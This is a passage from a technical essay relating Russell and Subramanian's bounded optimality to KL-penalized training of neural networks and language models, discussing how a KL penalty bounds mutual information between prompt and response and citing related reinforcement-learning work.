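Bounded optimality puts the limit somewhere else. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate what an agent does from the program that makes it do it. An agent function gives an action for every possible history of observations. An architecture M is a machine that can run certain programs, and since running a program takes time, M can implement only some agent functions. A perfectly rational agent has the best agent function of all, whether or not any machine could produce its actions in time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

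l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M across a set of environments E, weighted by how likely each one is.

Their example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. A program that searched every game to its end would find the best move but run out of time. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the computer can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal by definition, even if nobody can identify it.

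This definition can be applied to neural networks. The machine is a network with a fixed architecture that runs once per token, the programs are the possible settings of its weights, and the environments are the prompts it will receive. In the simplest case that Russell and Subramanian analyse, a machine chooses among decision procedures, each with a run time and a quality, and they mention feedforward neural networks as one kind of procedure. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For example, if three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the best choice for a 6-second deadline is the 5-second procedure.

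If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the best procedure is the one with the highest value of

quality − c · run time.

If two procedures produce the same outputs, an objective that penalizes computation time gives the slower one a lower score, but the KL-penalized objective gives them the same score.

Whether the KL penalty helps or hinders bounded optimality depends on the utility function. In the yes-or-no example, a network that can't tell the prompts apart does best by always answering "yes", which is right 90% of the time. If utility is the number of right answers, weights that do this are bounded-optimal, and training without a penalty leads towards them. With β at 0.5, the penalty moves the network away from this optimum, so it answers "yes" 83% of the time and is right on only 77% of prompts. The bounded-optimal network's KL from the reference is 0.69 nats, compared with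 0.24 for the penalized network.

The result can reverse when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the trusted model's score rose and then fell as policies moved away from their starting point. A penalty that stops a policy near the peak could leave its weights closer to bounded-optimal for the developer's real purpose. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for this because it treats utility as a statement of the designer's problem, external to the agent. The penalty would then help by protecting against a faulty reward, without changing the machine's limits.

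The KL penalty can't count as part of the utility, because the definition of bounded optimality requires a utility that depends only on what happens in the environment. The KL depends on the probability with which the policy gave its response, and a record of events contains the response but not that probability. If the penalty could count, the penalized optimum would be bounded-optimal automatically. With a utility that depends only on events, randomness never helps. As Ortega and colleagues explain, expected utility is a weighted average, so always choosing the best option does at least as well. The tilted optimum is wrong half the time on the hard question at β = 0.145, so it wouldn't be bounded-optimal if the network could represent a policy that is always right.

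A large trained network might be boundedly optimal, but nobody can check whether it has the best weights for its design. Russell and Subramanian's definition also deliberately leaves out the work of finding the best program. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning uses up time doing so, and they avoid this problem by having the designer optimize over programs in advance. Training a network also does the optimization before the agent runs.

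*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories of the human mind, including resource rationality, that rely on evolution to supply a mind that can do its work in reasonable time. It concludes that these theories move the hard problem from the mind to evolution, where it remains unsolved. Foster and colleagues' lower bounds on training samples suggest that something similar can happen when a developer moves a search from each answer into training.

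### What the penalty can cap

Simon's original 1955 proposal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, described behaviour compatible with both "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have. A KL penalty limits a policy's use of information under one condition.

The condition is that the reference ignores the prompt and has the same output probabilities every time. The average KL over prompts x then splits into two parts:

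average KL(π(·|x), ref) = I(prompt; response) + KL(π̄, ref).

Here I is the mutual information between prompt and response, and π̄ is the policy's average behaviour over all prompts. The second part is never negative, so the average KL is at least as large as the mutual information. Holding the average KL to 10 bits therefore ensures that responses carry at most 10 bits about the prompt. When the reference equals π̄, the second part is zero and, as Gottwald and Braun note, the average KL is exactly the mutual information.

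The earlier policies that print 128-bit strings show both parts. Each prints its favoured string half the time and otherwise follows a uniform reference.

| Policy | Average KL (bits) | Information about the prompt (bits) | Shift in average behaviour (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Reversal | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Hash | 63 | 63 | 0 |

The fixed-string policy ignores the prompt, so its KL comes entirely from a change in its average output distribution. The outputs of the other two policies carry equal amounts of information about the prompt, however much their computations differ.

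The information in an output and the computation needed to produce it can differ just as much in ordinary cases. Copying a 1,000-bit string from the prompt passes on 1,000 bits and takes almost no computation. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-hard, but the "yes" or "no" answer passes on at most one bit.

A cap on information does limit what a policy can achieve. Suppose each prompt has one right answer out of 1,000, each answer is right equally often across prompts, and the reference picks at random. A policy that is right half the time needs at least 2.76 nats of information about the prompt. A network limited to 2.76 nats can't be right more than half the time, even with unlimited computation, so the cap bounds rationality in a sense without limiting how much the network computes.

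Language models usually don't meet the condition, because their reference receives the same prompt as the policy. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) works out the general case. It divides the policy's input into a part that the reference also receives and a part hidden from the reference. The average KL is at least as large as the information that the policy's actions carry about the hidden part, given the visible part. If the reference receives the whole input, this lower bound is zero. For example, a policy identical to a reference that already reverses strings perfectly has a KL of zero and still passes on all 128 bits.

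Galashov and colleagues deliberately give the reference less information than the main policy. The reference, which they call the default policy, is a second network that learns to imitate the main one during training. For a simulated walking body, the default policy might receive information about the body's posture but not about the goal. It then learns the average way of walking across all goals, and the penalty discourages the main policy from changing its gait for a particular goal unless the change earns enough extra reward. If the default policy received all the same information, it could copy the main policy and the penalty would vanish. On some tasks this arrangement sped up learning significantly.

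The paper cites bounded rationality as part of its motivation, including the idea that agents trade reward against computational effort. Its method limits how much the goal influences the body's movements, but the main network still takes in the goal and runs in full at every step, even when the goal makes no difference to the action. Training also requires running a second network.

Limiting how much the situation influences an agent's moves has effects that don't depend on saving effort. Wu and Sims trained simulated agents on a sequence of 20 variations of each grid, with 100 episodes on each variation. Agents with heavier penalties lost less reward when the grid changed, because they relied less on the details of the old one, but they also earned less once they adapted. An agent without a penalty computes each move in the same way as the penalized agents and ends up better suited to each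 grid.

A learned reference can also let an agent use some information about the situation before it searches. In a second version of their agent, Hihn and colleagues trained several proposal networks and added a first stage that chooses one of them for each situation. Their objective penalizes the information used in this choice separately from the information used in the search that follows. In their experiments, having several networks helped more when the agent had more search steps in total.

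If the penalty applied only to the second stage, the agent could lower its KL by choosing a network that already suits the situation, without using less information overall. The penalty in language-model training has this form. The reference adapts to every prompt without penalty, and the KL term penalizes only the policy's departure from the reference.
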